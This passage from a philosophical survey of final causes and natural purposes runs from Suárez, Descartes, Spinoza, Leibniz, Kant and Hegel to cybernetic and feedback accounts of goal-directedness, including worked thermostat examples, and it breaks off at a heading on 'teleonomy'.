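Aristotle could have accepted much of this, because he too explained the nest by the swallow's form. But he thought the form was also the end. Buridan kept the form as a present cause and reserved final causes for rational agents. Even in the swallow's case, they differ in more than terminology, since Buridan gave up the claim that the form works as it does because chicks are good for swallows.

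### Suárez and the fire that God helps to burn

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez tried to preserve ends in nature without attributing knowledge of them to fires or swallows. In his *Metaphysical Disputations* (1597), a final cause works by attracting a will, and it can attract only what knows it. Pasnau's *Intentionality and Final Causes* (2001) notes that Suárez still thought the real end does the attracting. Knowledge of the end was only a condition for this attraction, much as wood must be near a fire to burn.

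Nothing can attract a fire in this sense, so burning, considered as the fire's own action, has a definite result but no final cause. Suárez solved the problem by holding that God acts together with every creature in everything it does, so that a single action comes from both. The burning is therefore God's action too, and God does have an end in view.

An archer has nothing more to do once the arrow has left the bow, but Suárez's God keeps acting together with natural things. This protects the principle that all nature acts for ends, but the end enters entirely through God's part in the action. A physicist who studies only the fire's part will find an efficient cause and its usual effect. Pasnau cites a study by Stephan Schmid, who finds Suárez explicit that every kind of cause has to work along the lines of an efficient cause. By 1600, a philosopher could stop looking for ends in fires without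 contradicting the most sophisticated scholastic theory of ends.

### Descartes and Boyle on knowing God's purposes

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argues that the search for final causes is useless in physics. He reasons that his own mind is weak and limited while God is infinite, so God can do countless things for reasons Descartes could never discover. He therefore thinks it would be rash to claim to know God's purposes.

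Descartes accepted that God has purposes but thought them all equally hidden from us. His argument against explaining nature by purposes works only if any purpose in nature would have to be God's. If an acorn had an end of its own, as Aristotle thought, that end would not be hidden just because God's purposes are. Pierre Gassendi objected that the valves of the heart plainly show what they are for. Descartes answered that such workmanship may lead us to admire its maker but cannot tell us why he made it.

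In the sixth *Meditation*, Descartes compares the human body to a clock and observes that a badly made clock follows the laws of nature as exactly as a good one. A man with dropsy, a disease in which fluid collects in the body, may feel thirsty although a drink will harm him. As a machine, his body isn't doing anything wrong, and we call it disordered only because we compare it with a healthy one. But the man is a mind united with a body, and his sensations are there to tell the mind what is good or bad for the whole person. For Descartes, his thirst is a real error only because of this union. The historian Alison Simmons finds a latent teleology in this account of the senses, which suggests that Descartes removed ends from physics but not from human beings.

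Robert Boyle was as committed a mechanist as Descartes but thought him far too cautious about purposes in nature. Boyle compared the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, whose statues move at the right hours with no further help from the clockmaker. Because the clock has both a mechanism and a purpose, finding a mechanism is no evidence against a purpose.

In his *Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688), Boyle imagines a peasant finding an elaborate sundial in a mathematician's garden. When the peasant sees the shadow pass the numbered lines, he can safely conclude that the sundial was meant to tell the time, though it would be presumptuous to claim to know everything it was for. In the same way, Boyle argues, we can know that eyes are for seeing without knowing the rest of God's plans. This is a good answer to Descartes's claim that all divine purposes are equally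 hidden, although Boyle takes for granted that someone made the eye.

Boyle could also cite William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood. He reports that Harvey told him the idea first came from noticing that the valves in the veins let blood flow towards the heart but not back. Harvey didn't believe that nature had placed so many valves without design, so he asked what the arrangement could be for. The story shows that looking for purposes can be useful in physiology, but not that anyone intended the valves, because Harvey needed only the idea that they have a use.

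Ruse (2023), in *Darwin and Design*, complains that Boyle solved the problem of organisms by moving them out of science and into religion. The passages Ruse quotes support only part of this, because Boyle keeps ends within science. He lets a naturalist, working as a naturalist, infer what some of an animal's parts are for from how they are used. He leaves to theology the later inference to an intelligent designer, which explains why there are ends at all.

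### Spinoza's case against purposes in nature

Baruch Spinoza attacked the idea that God has purposes, which Descartes had not disputed. The appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677) begins with an account of how people came to believe it. They are born ignorant of the causes of things but aware that they seek what is useful to them. They find that eyes are useful for seeing, teeth for chewing and the sun for light. Knowing that they did not provide these things themselves, they conclude that some ruler of nature, like them but more powerful, provided them for human use. When storms and diseases strike the pious and impious alike, they say that the gods' judgements are beyond human understanding.

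Spinoza knew that explaining why people believe in natural purposes doesn't show that there are none, so he also argued against them, partly from his view of God. He argued that everything follows from God's nature by necessity, so God never chooses one thing as a means to another. He added that a God who acted for an end would want something he lacked. Avicenna had also thought that a perfect being can't desire anything beyond itself, but he concluded that God acts for God's own sake, whereas Spinoza concluded that God doesn't act for an end at all.

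Spinoza then criticizes people who argue from coincidence. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they say that it fell in order to kill him. An opponent replies that the wind blew it down just as the man was walking past. They ask why the wind was blowing then and why the man was there. The opponent answers that the sea had grown rough the day before and that a friend had invited the man. They keep asking for causes until the opponent runs out of answers, and then they appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza calls the refuge of ignorance.

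Spinoza is right that being unable to list all of an event's causes is not evidence that it had a purpose. His reply works well for the stone, which fell once, but less well for front teeth, which come up sharp in one child after another. He says that people who marvel at the human body make the same mistake about its structure, but he doesn't offer another explanation of why the parts suit their uses.

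Spinoza's most general objection is that the doctrine of final causes "turns Nature completely upside down", because it treats the effect as the cause. Pasnau illustrates this with a stone that falls and kills someone, where the death would then be the cause of the fall. Aquinas had considered a similar objection centuries earlier and replied that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention.

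Jonathan Bennett thinks Spinoza must have meant more than that future events can't cause present ones, since hardly anyone believes they can. He takes Spinoza to deny that even our present thoughts about the future explain what we do. Pasnau answers that the belief in future causes was common enough to be worth attacking. Avicenna and his followers said that the end itself is a cause, and not merely the thought of it, because the same form can exist both in the mind and in the world. Even Ockham allowed future events to be causes.

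Spinoza's account of human purposes seems to favour Pasnau. In the preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics*, he says that to call habitation the final cause of a house means only that somebody imagined the comforts of home life and had an appetite to build. The appetite, he says, is really an efficient cause. This is close to what Averroes said about the bathhouse in the soul. Bennett can still reply that Spinoza explains the building by the appetite, and not by what the appetite is about.

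### Leibniz's two orders of explanation

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that a mechanical explanation and an explanation by purpose could both be complete. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he imagines a historian who explains a prince's capture of a fortress by saying that a spark released particles of gunpowder, which drove a hard, heavy body against the walls, while the metal of the cannon held together. This may all be true, but it leaves out the prince's foresight in choosing the time and the means. Leibniz then recommends the passage of the *Phaedo* in which Socrates complains about Anaxagoras.

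Socrates treated his bones as a mere condition of his sitting in prison, but Leibniz gives physical causes a larger role. In the *Monadology* (1714), he says that bodies follow the laws of efficient causes, and souls follow the laws of final causes, through appetites, ends and means. When the woman takes her evening walk, each movement of her legs follows from earlier movements in matter, and her decision follows from her earlier perceptions and desires. The two series don't interfere with each other, and they agree because God arranged from the start that they would.

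If the movements of matter completely explain a person's steps, her goal may seem superfluous. Leibniz replied that the laws of motion aren't necessary in the way the truths of geometry are, so there must be a reason why these laws hold and not others. The reason, he argued, is that a wise God chose the best. He thought that considering God's wisdom could even guide research, as when we find the path of a ray of light by asking which route is easiest. On this view, ends explain the mechanical order as a whole without filling any gaps in it. But this reply depends on the claim that somebody had to choose the laws, which Spinoza denied.

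Leibniz also attributed ends to things that do not think. He held that the world ultimately consists of simple substances, or monads, each with perceptions and appetites, and that most of these perceptions involve no awareness. A bacterium could then have a goal of its own, not just one God has for it. This is one way to specify Avicenna's "something analogous". Leibniz still requires that something represent the end, but he doesn't require thought or consciousness. Whether he accepts that ends need minds depends on whether something that perceives without awareness counts as a mind.

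### One conditional, two conclusions

Aquinas, Boyle and Spinoza disagree about almost everything here except a single conditional. Let $E$ stand for "a thing without a mind has an end" and $M$ for "some mind directs it to that end". They reason as follows:

$$\text{Aquinas and Boyle: } E \to M,\; E,\; \text{so } M \qquad\qquad \text{Spinoza: } E \to M,\; \text{not } M,\; \text{so not } E$$

Descartes also accepts that natural ends require a directing mind ($E \to M$), and adds that we can't know what that mind intends. Once philosophers agreed on this conditional, anyone who removed God's purposes from physics also removed natural ends. Aristotle had denied the conditional, and Aquinas's Fifth Way and Spinoza's *Ethics* both assume he was wrong without refuting him.

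The conditional became hard to resist because philosophers' idea of a cause changed. Pasnau argues that medieval writers came to think of every cause as a particular thing that helps to produce a particular effect. When told that it rains to make the corn grow, they asked how a crop that hasn't grown yet could influence today's weather. The only plausible answer was that somebody had the crop in mind. Aristotle had asked what kind of process this is and what it tends towards, and answering that doesn't require the crop to act before it exists.

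Several recent historians think the usual story, in which modern science rejected final causes, is exaggerated. Boyle and Leibniz defended them openly, and doubts about ends in nature were already three centuries old when Descartes wrote. Don Garrett makes the most surprising case in a 1999 essay on the early modern rationalists, arguing that Spinoza's view of teleology is closer to Aristotle's than Leibniz's is.

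Garrett's evidence is Spinoza's doctrine that each thing, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its being. This striving belongs to the thing itself and was not given to it by a designer for a purpose. Bennett finds no goals in the doctrine. He thinks a thing simply does what follows from its nature, and that this tends to preserve it. Garrett thinks the thing does what it does *because* this tends to preserve it. If Garrett is right, Spinoza denied that God imposes purposes on nature but accepted that natural things have ends of their own. But Spinoza also held that all things are animate in some degree, so he is not a clear example of a philosopher who accepted ends without minds.

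## Natural purposes in Kant and Hegel

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant agreed with Aquinas that a purpose comes from a mind, and with Ockham that nobody can prove nature has purposes. He added that people must still treat a living thing as if it had purposes in order to study it. A generation later, G. W. F. Hegel replied that living things really have purposes and that no mind has to supply them.

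### A purpose as the effect of a concept

Kant defines a purpose as a thing that exists, or has the form it has, because of a concept of it. His example is a house that someone builds to rent out. The house brings in rent, but the owner built it because he already had the idea of that income, so the idea of the effect comes before the cause. Kant calls the capacity to act on such ideas a will.

This definition makes an intentional agent, though not necessarily a human one, part of what "purpose" means, because only a being that has concepts and acts on them can produce a purpose in this sense. Anyone who accepts the definition has therefore already accepted most of the argument that purposes require an agent.

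Kant also allows us to call a thing *purposive* in a weaker sense, if we can understand how it is possible only by supposing that a will arranged it, without claiming that any will did. His theory of organisms depends on this difference between how we have to explain a thing and how it came about.

### The tree and the watch

Kant imagines a man who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. The man concludes that a rational being drew it, because the odds against the wind, the sea or passing animals making such a figure are too great. The hexagon is a purpose, but a work of art and not a product of nature.

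Usefulness isn't enough to make something in nature a purpose. In Lapland, snow makes sledging possible and reindeer help people to travel. Elsewhere in the far north, the sea brings driftwood to places without trees. Kant thinks it would be arbitrary to say that these things exist for the inhabitants' benefit, since we see no reason why anyone had to live there. He calls this kind of usefulness external purposiveness. He thinks that if nature contains purposes at all, we should look for them in how a thing is organised internally.

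Kant's main example is a tree, which he says is both cause and effect of itself in three ways. First, it produces other trees of the same kind, so the kind continues. Second, it produces itself as an individual by growing, because it turns the matter it absorbs into its own distinctive material. Third, its parts maintain one another. The tree produces the leaves, but the leaves keep the tree alive, and stripping them off repeatedly will kill it.

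From this example Kant draws two conditions that a thing must meet to be a *natural purpose*:

1. Its parts, both in their existence and in their form, are possible only through their relation to the whole.
2. Its parts produce one another, and so form the whole by their own causality.

A watch meets the first condition but not the second. Each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but a watchmaker made them all, and no wheel makes another wheel. A watch doesn't replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches. The thermostat is like the watch by this test, and the bacterium, which builds and repairs its own membrane, is like the tree. Current organisational accounts of function start from something close to Kant's second condition.

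### Why the two conditions conflict

The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. James Kreines (2008), in *The Logic of Life*, reconstructs Kant's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A part can benefit the whole only once the part is there.
2. So the benefit can't have influenced the earlier process that formed the part, unless a concept of the whole guided that process.
3. If the thing organises itself, the concept can't come from a designer outside it.
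4. The parts are matter, and matter has no concepts or intentions.
5. So we cannot understand how a material thing could organise itself and also be a purpose.

Kant considers and rejects three ways to explain the organisation of living things. Comparing nature to art implies a craftsman outside nature. Saying that matter itself is alive contradicts his conception of matter. If we add a soul, then either the soul uses matter that is already organised, which leaves the organisation unexplained, or it builds the body and so acts as a craftsman. He concludes that the organisation of living things is, strictly speaking, unlike any kind of causality we know.

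This doesn't make natural purposes impossible. As Kreines emphasises, Kant thinks the concept is consistent and that something beyond space and time might satisfy it in a way we can't grasp, but we can't know whether anything does. The conclusion also depends on Kant's demand that we try to explain every material whole by its parts, and Aaron Wells reports that scholars disagree about how Kant justified that demand.

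### A rule for inquiry

Kant treats teleology as *regulative*, meaning it guides research without describing what produces organisms. He sets out two conflicting statements: that all material things are possible by mechanical laws alone, and that some are not. He thinks reason can prove neither.

Kant treats mechanism and purpose as two instructions for research, and a researcher can follow both. We should look for mechanical explanations of everything, as far as we can, and when we study organisms, we should also ask what the parts are for. Anatomists already assume that nothing in an animal is there in vain. Kant thinks they can't give this up, just as physicists can't give up the principle that nothing happens by chance. On this view, Harvey was right to ask what the valves in the veins were for, but his success doesn't show that anything put them there for that use.

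Kant lets naturalists speak of nature's wisdom or economy. But he thinks it is preposterous to treat nature itself as intelligent, and presumptuous to place an architect above it. He also warns against using God to explain nature's purposes and then using those purposes to prove that God exists.

Kant traces the need for teleology to the human mind. We understand things by bringing particular cases under general concepts, and the general laws we know leave many details open. The way an organism's parts fit together therefore looks like a coincidence unless we imagine a plan. A mind that did not work from general concepts might find mechanism sufficient to explain organisms. Kant doesn't claim that such a mind exists, but he uses the possibility to show that our need for a plan may come from how we think rather than from organisms themselves.

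Kant thus accepts that the concept of a purpose includes the idea of an agent, and that people can understand organisms only by thinking of an agent. But he does not accept that an agent must have produced them.

### A Newton for a blade of grass

Kant's best-known statement of this view is in section 75 of the *Critique*, where he says it is absurd to hope for another Newton who will explain how even a blade of grass is produced by natural laws that no intention has arranged. He adds that it would be presumptuous to deny that nature has some hidden way of producing grass without any intention. The remark is about the limits of human explanation and is not an argument for a designer.

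Kant presents this limit as certain, and Darwin's 1859 theory is an obvious challenge to it. Natural selection explains why grass has parts that suit its way of life without appealing to anyone's intention. A defender of Kant can reply that selection works on plants that already grow and reproduce, and that these abilities were what puzzled Kant about the tree. This reply is much less persuasive now that biochemists can explain a good deal of how plants grow and reproduce.

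What a new Newton would have to explain depends on what Kant means by a mechanical explanation. Hannah Ginsborg, in *Two Kinds of Mechanical Inexplicability in Kant and Aristotle* (2004), distinguishes two ways such explanations can fail. In the first, the basic forces of matter can't account for the thing. This is true of a watch as well as a tree, since attraction and repulsion don't explain why pieces of metal came together to tell the time. The second applies only to organisms, which are unlike machines because they grow, repair themselves and reproduce.

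Ginsborg's distinction helps explain why Kant needs two conditions. We think of a tree as a purpose, as we do a watch, because matter's own forces don't seem to account for it. But we can't explain the tree by a maker, as we do the watch, because the tree isn't like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginsborg finds a parallel in Aristotle's reasons for holding that living things have ends of their own.

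Unlike Ginsborg, Peter McLaughlin thinks that, for Kant, a mechanical explanation accounts for a whole by properties its parts would have even outside it. Machines are then the model of what we can explain mechanically, and only organisms cannot be explained this way. A biologist could then answer Kant by showing that an organism's parts would have the relevant properties on their own, but on Ginsborg's reading the biologist would also have to show how the basic forces of matter could bring such parts together.

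### Kant's rule in biology

Some biologists tried to follow Kant's rule. Early in the nineteenth century, researchers in what became organic chemistry asked whether living systems were only complicated chemical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on a 1982 study by Timothy Lenoir, describes a "teleo-mechanist" group who treated the organism as both means and end while also looking for mechanisms. Such a researcher could describe digestion as a series of chemical reactions, but would pick out those reactions because they keep the animal alive.

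The vitalists, by contrast, thought that physical properties could not explain the organisation of living things, so they posited a vital force. This is a claim about what produces organisms, and Kant's rule is meant to avoid such claims.

The rule has a weakness, however. As Ruse recognised, the structure of the human mind can't fully justify talk of purposes. It may explain why we ask what parts are for, but not why the answers turn out so well. Kant can only say that the reason, if there is one, lies beyond what we can know.

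Hugh Desmond and Philippe Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, defend a modern version of Kant's view. They argue that biology can't do without explanations such as "Arctic poppies turn in order to get more sun", but that agency isn't a property of organisms in the way that mass is. They think we see agency in organisms because we are rational agents ourselves, not because our brains are slow or evolved to see agents everywhere. They disagree both with theorists who treat such explanations as shorthand for explanations by natural selection and with those who think that organisms literally have purposes.

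Desmond and Huneman's own definition of an agent makes this position difficult to hold. They say an agent must have some state as its purpose, bring that state about as fully as possible when its surroundings change, and be a cause of its own success. They include the last requirement to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, but it describes a real difference between a poppy and a marble. They could reply that calling any state a "purpose" already involves our point of view, but they would then need to explain why we don't describe the marble the same way.

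### Hegel on purposes from outside

In the *Science of Logic*, Hegel counts the distinction between external and inner purposiveness among Kant's great services to philosophy. It is close to the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purposes. But he thinks Kant avoided the main question of whether mechanism or purpose is the true account of a thing. Hegel says the two principles conflict just as much when we call them maxims. That seems wrong, since a person can use two methods without contradicting themselves. His better point is that Kant answers a question about organisms by describing how we judge them.

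Hegel then argues that purposes imposed from outside can't be the only kind. A builder uses tools to make a house, but the house is itself a means to shelter, and it provides shelter only by standing up to weather that slowly wears it away. A clock's wheels also wear out in use. Whatever an external purpose produces is a means to something further. If all purposes were like this, there would be means but no final end. Hegel concludes that external purposes depend on something that is an end in itself.

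Kant had noticed a similar regress in nature. Grass feeds the ox and the ox feeds people, but this series doesn't explain why people should exist. Kant inferred only that usefulness can't prove that anything in nature is a purpose. Hegel drew the stronger conclusion that there must be inner purposes.

The argument works against someone who thinks every purpose is like a clock's. But the regress could also end with a person, since a family may want shelter for its own sake. To extend the argument to trees, Hegel would have to show that inner purposes don't depend on wanting anything. Edgar Maraguat (2022), in *Hegel's Case for Means and Ends*, finds an apparently conclusive case for the concepts of means and end in Hegel's chapter on teleology, but says it is entirely abstract. It can't show by itself that any organism has an end.

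Scholars also disagree about how far Hegel meant to take the idea. Kreines, in *The Reality and Priority of Immanent Teleology* (2020), says that Hegel defends a teleological metaphysics. Kevin Thompson denies that Hegel took final causes to be the basis of the whole world. Hegel could be right about organisms on either reading.

### The tiger's claws

In the chapter on life, Hegel says that a living thing has parts that are means and ends for one another, takes in material from its surroundings to maintain itself, and reproduces its kind. Only the first of these features appears in Kant's two conditions. Kant knew that trees feed and reproduce, but he didn't use this to solve his problem.

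Kreines (2008) argues that Hegel's solution depends on reproduction. Kant asks how the good that a tiger's claws will do could influence their growth, which happens earlier. Hegel can reply that claws of the same kind helped earlier tigers to survive and breed, and that this tiger exists, and has claws, partly because they did. The tiger therefore has claws because of what such claws do for tigers, and this explanation doesn't require anything to act backwards in time or anyone to think of a tiger in advance.

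Kant said that a purpose requires a prior concept of the whole. Hegel accepts this, but says that the "concept" is the species, which already exists in the parents. He credits the basic idea to Aristotle. Both reject premise 2 of the argument for an agent, since the form exists in advance without anyone representing it.

Tigers inherit useless features as well as useful ones, so the likeness between parent and offspring can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the useless features, the claws helped earlier tigers live long enough to breed. This benefit explains why the claws are for something, and inheritance explains how the benefit could affect a later animal.

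Hegel also has to show that the purpose is the tiger's own, even though the tiger gets its structure from other animals, its parents. Kreines answers that the tiger and its parents share a nature, so the structure doesn't come from something foreign to it. This requires species to be real features of the world and not just convenient groupings. Hegel believed that species are real, though he allowed for intermediate forms. Philosophers of biology still disagree about whether they are.

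Kreines acknowledges that the reconstruction doesn't explain how living things could arise from mere matter, or address how species began or whether they did. He argues that Kant's problem was narrower, since Kant already accepted that living things exist and that we can't explain them from the laws of matter. Kreines also doesn't claim to settle the dispute between Kant and Hegel. But the gap about origins matters, as it did for Aristotle, because the first animals with claws had no ancestors that claws had helped.

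Kreines answers the objection that Hegel has replaced purposes with something else by arguing that Hegel meets Kant's own standard, which is that the parts must be there because of their relation to the whole. That is Kant's first condition on a natural purpose, and a tiger's claws seem to meet it. But they don't meet his original definition of a purpose, which requires an idea of the effect to come first, because a species isn't anybody's idea. Kant could therefore insist that the claws have no purpose in his sense. That definition makes purposes depend on minds from the start, though, and he would still have to accept that tigers have claws because of what claws do.

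## Goal-directedness as self-correcting behaviour

Kant's definition made a mind part of what "purpose" means. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a definition that mentions only observable behaviour, and argued that animals and some machines have purposes in the same sense. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had earlier tried, during the Second World War, to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it had to forecast, from tracking data, where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell got there. The 1943 paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

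### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

*Behavior, purpose and teleology* describes an object by how it and its surroundings affect each other, regardless of what the object is made of. It defines output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that changes the object. A cat and a homing torpedo can therefore behave in the same way, even though they are made of different materials.

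Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, sets out the paper's classification. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if it is directed at a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with some other object or event. The paper calls purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if negative feedback corrects it while it is under way. In negative feedback, the effects of what a system has just done return to it as input and reduce its distance from the goal. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is too fast to correct once it has begun.

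The paper isn't entirely consistent, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" loosely there, to mean a signal from the prey that starts the strike but doesn't steer it.

### A thermostat in a cold room

Suppose someone turns a thermostat's dial to 20 degrees. The metal strip switches the heating on when the room cools to 19.5 degrees and off when it warms to 20.5. It is 5 degrees outside, and the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. The room's temperature $T$ then changes, in degrees per hour, at the rate

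$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 6u - k(T-5)$$

Here $u$ is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off, and $k$ measures how quickly the room leaks heat. With the window shut, let $k$ be 0.2. Near 20 degrees the room loses 3 degrees an hour, and the heating adds 6. The temperature therefore rises or falls by about 3 degrees an hour and takes about 20 minutes to get from one threshold to the other.

Now someone opens the window slightly, and $k$ rises to 0.3. The room cools from 20.5 to 19.5 in about 13 minutes and takes about 40 to warm up again. The temperature stays in the same range, but the heating now runs for three-quarters of the time instead of half. The thermostat's strip responds only to the temperature, not to the window, and the temperature depends in turn on what the heating has just done.

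With the window wide open, $k$ is 0.5, and at 20 degrees the room loses heat faster than the heating can supply it. The heating stays on, but the room cools towards 17 degrees, where it loses heat as fast as the heating supplies it. If someone then shuts the window, the room warms back up to 20.5 degrees in a little over an hour, and the old cycle resumes.

When a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating in a 17-degree room, the causes are the present temperature and the present setting of the thermostat's strip, not the future temperature of 20 degrees. Feedback therefore involves no backward causation, and this explanation holds even if the room never gets warm.

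### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the proposal in *Philosophy of Science* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to nearly everything in their paper. His targets included their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation" and their claim that a system can reach a final condition.

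The word "correlation" caused trouble because it also applies to things that have no purpose. A stone dropped down a well ends up in a definite relation to the bottom, but nobody thinks that getting there was the stone's purpose. Taylor also pointed to a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it.

According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This revision is consistent, but it makes purposes so common that we no longer learn much about an animal by finding that it has one.

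Taylor also remarked that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes. A woman about to go for a walk knows what the walk is for before she stands up. A defender of the 1943 paper can fairly answer that how she knows her purpose is a separate question from what the purpose consists in. But the defender still has to explain why her purpose should consist in behaviour when she can know it without observing her behaviour.

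The two sides also disagreed about whose purpose a machine has. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought it belonged to the machine. As Tugby reports, they argued that a weapon could end up persistently hunting targets its designers never intended. The example shows that a machine can behave in ways its designers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that the machine has a purpose of its own. Nahas thinks that artefacts have purposes only because agents make and use them, drawing on Hans Jonas's complaint that feedback systems have no purposes of their own.

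### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and later Ernest Nagel tried to define self-correcting behaviour more exactly, using two properties. *Persistence* is a system's return to a path towards its goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is its ability to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. Braithwaite counted different surroundings as different starting points, as well as different positions in the same surroundings.

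An investigator can test for both properties without knowing how a system works inside, by changing its situation and seeing which result it keeps reaching. This matters for the view that a part's function is its contribution to a system's goal, which would be circular if we had to know the parts' functions before we could identify the goal.

Nagel formalised this idea for a system in a goal state $G$, whose parts are in states $A_x$, $B_y$, $C_z$ and so on. A "primary variation" is a change in one of these states that would take the system out of $G$ if the others stayed the same. The system is directively organised towards $G$ if the other parts change in response, keeping it in $G$ or bringing it back. Nagel adds a variable to cover changes in the surroundings. His example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust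 when a person takes in more or less water.

The thermostat shows why Nagel thought this organisation comes in degrees. Let $f$ be the fraction of the time for which the heating runs. To keep the room near 20 degrees, the heat supplied must equal the heat lost:

$$6f = 15k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 2.5k$$

Since $f$ can't be more than 1, this thermostat can compensate for leaks only up to $k = 0.4$. A stronger heater would extend the range and make the system more persistent.

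Nagel holds that saying the heating runs in order to keep the room at 20 degrees adds nothing to the facts about what causes it to run. It only emphasizes the outcome of the process, while a mechanical explanation emphasizes the conditions that start it. If he is right, biologists can keep talking about goals without believing in anything that physics leaves out.

Human beings fit the account less well than thermostats do. Okasha observes that some people pursue a goal only briefly, and that people may give up after a first attempt fails. A woman who drops her evening walks after a week was still walking for her health during that week. He thinks we call her behaviour goal-directed because of what she had in mind, not because it resembled the regulation of her body temperature.

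### The marble and the governor

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever it starts, so it seems to show both persistence and plasticity. To avoid counting the marble as goal-directed, Nagel required that the variables controlling a system be independent of each other, which he called "orthogonal".

His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed while the arms hang at any angle, because no law of nature ties one to the other. Similarly, if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the room can be at any temperature with the heating on or off. The marble is different. For a marble of mass $m$ at a small distance $x$ from the bottom of a bowl of radius $r$, the force pulling it back is about

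$$F = -\frac{mgx}{r}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Once we know where the marble is, the laws of motion fix the force, and nobody can disconnect them.

Okasha finds this requirement "somewhat obscure", and it may not exclude everything Nagel wanted to exclude. A weight hanging from a spring returns to rest after a push, like a pendulum. But if someone unhooks the weight, it can be at any height whatever the spring's length. Those variables are independent by the test Nagel applied to the governor, yet the weight doesn't seem any more goal-directed than the marble.

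Frederick Adams and others instead required an actual feedback mechanism, with something like a sensor. This excludes the marble, the pendulum and the weight more convincingly. The thermostat's strip supplies almost no heat, but it controls the boiler that supplies the rest, and a pendulum has no comparable part. However, this requirement concerns a system's internal workings, so anyone who adopts it can no longer define goals by outward behaviour alone.

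### The empty mouse hole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole that has no mouse in it. The cat is plainly after a mouse, but it can't be steering by signals from its target, as a torpedo does, because the target isn't there. For the same reason, it can't have several routes to catching the mouse. Tugby gives the similar case of scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist.

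Feedback can explain some behaviour whose goal is missing, though some critics conclude that it can't explain any. A thermostat takes its signals from the room as it is, and the room exists even if it never reaches 20 degrees. Feedback can therefore handle a goal that is an unrealised state of an existing thing. The difficulty arises when the goal involves an object, such as a mouse, that doesn't exist.

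One reply appeals to what would happen in other circumstances. The cat is after a mouse because it would pounce if a mouse came out. Tugby tests this reply on another of Scheffler's animals, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. On this reply, the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose it is freezing outside, and when the door opens the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. Then it is false that the dog would leave if the door opened, even though it was trying to get out.

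Adding "provided its goal hasn't changed" would make the definition of a goal circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" would only hide the circularity, since we would have to know what the dog was after to say which conditions were ideal.

Tugby also asks what makes such conditionals true. In the dog's case, the natural answer is that it wants to get out, but that is the kind of fact Nagel hoped to explain. The thermostat's case has a better answer, which is that the heating would come on if the room cooled because of how the strip, the wire and the boiler are connected. An electrician can describe those connections without mentioning a goal.

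### One mechanism, several goals

Even when a system reaches a steady result, its behaviour may fit more than one account of its goal. Suppose a builder fits the thermostat right beside a radiator. The air around the strip stays close to 20 degrees while the far side of the room stays at 15. The thermostat is failing if its goal is a warm room, but it is succeeding if its goal is to keep the strip at 20 degrees, and it will keep the strip at that temperature even when someone opens a window.

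A well-placed thermostat can be described equally well as regulating the temperature of the room or that of its own sensing strip. If it is moved to a spot where the two temperatures differ, then on a purely behavioural test its goal is the strip's temperature, though anyone who lives in the house would say it is the room's. Larry Wright's formula, on which a thing is for an effect if it is there because it has that effect, supports the residents' answer, but only by bringing in the reason people install thermostats.

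The problem is worse when the behaviour achieves no result. Tugby mentions nights when his baby son must have cried while his parents slept through it. There seems to be a fact about whether the baby was crying for milk, for a cuddle or to play, but the crying alone doesn't determine which.

Adams proposed that a representation inside the system fixes its goal. The position of the thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, even if the room never reaches it. The same idea would explain the case of the cat at the empty mouse hole, because a cat can represent a mouse that isn't there. Andrew Woodfield thought such talk about machines was only a metaphor, and Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat could literally represent a state that doesn't exist. The dial doesn't settle the dispute about the radiator either. People read the numbers on it as room temperatures, but the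 thermostat would work the same way without them.

The feedback account therefore partly answers premise 2 of the argument for an agent, which says that what does not yet exist can make a difference now only if something represents it. If the strip's setting doesn't represent anything, the thermostat is a counterexample, since the setting still links the present heating to a temperature the room hasn't reached. If the setting does represent that temperature, the thermostat is consistent with premise 2, but then something without a mind represents a result. That counts against premise 3 unless such representing falls short of representing a result *as an end*. The defender of the argument can also say that 20 degrees is a goal only because a person chose it. To answer that, the feedback account would have to explain why one result that a mechanism stabilises, rather than another, is its goal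 when no person has chosen any of them.

Nagel's account is a weaker objection to premise 2. It describes a pattern of compensation and deliberately leaves open which mechanism produces it, so every case might involve a representation. The same is true of the 1943 paper if Nahas reads it correctly. The paper says that purposefulness is independent of causality, and he takes this to mean that purposes belong to the study of behaviour and causes to the study of inner workings.

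### The word "teleonomy"

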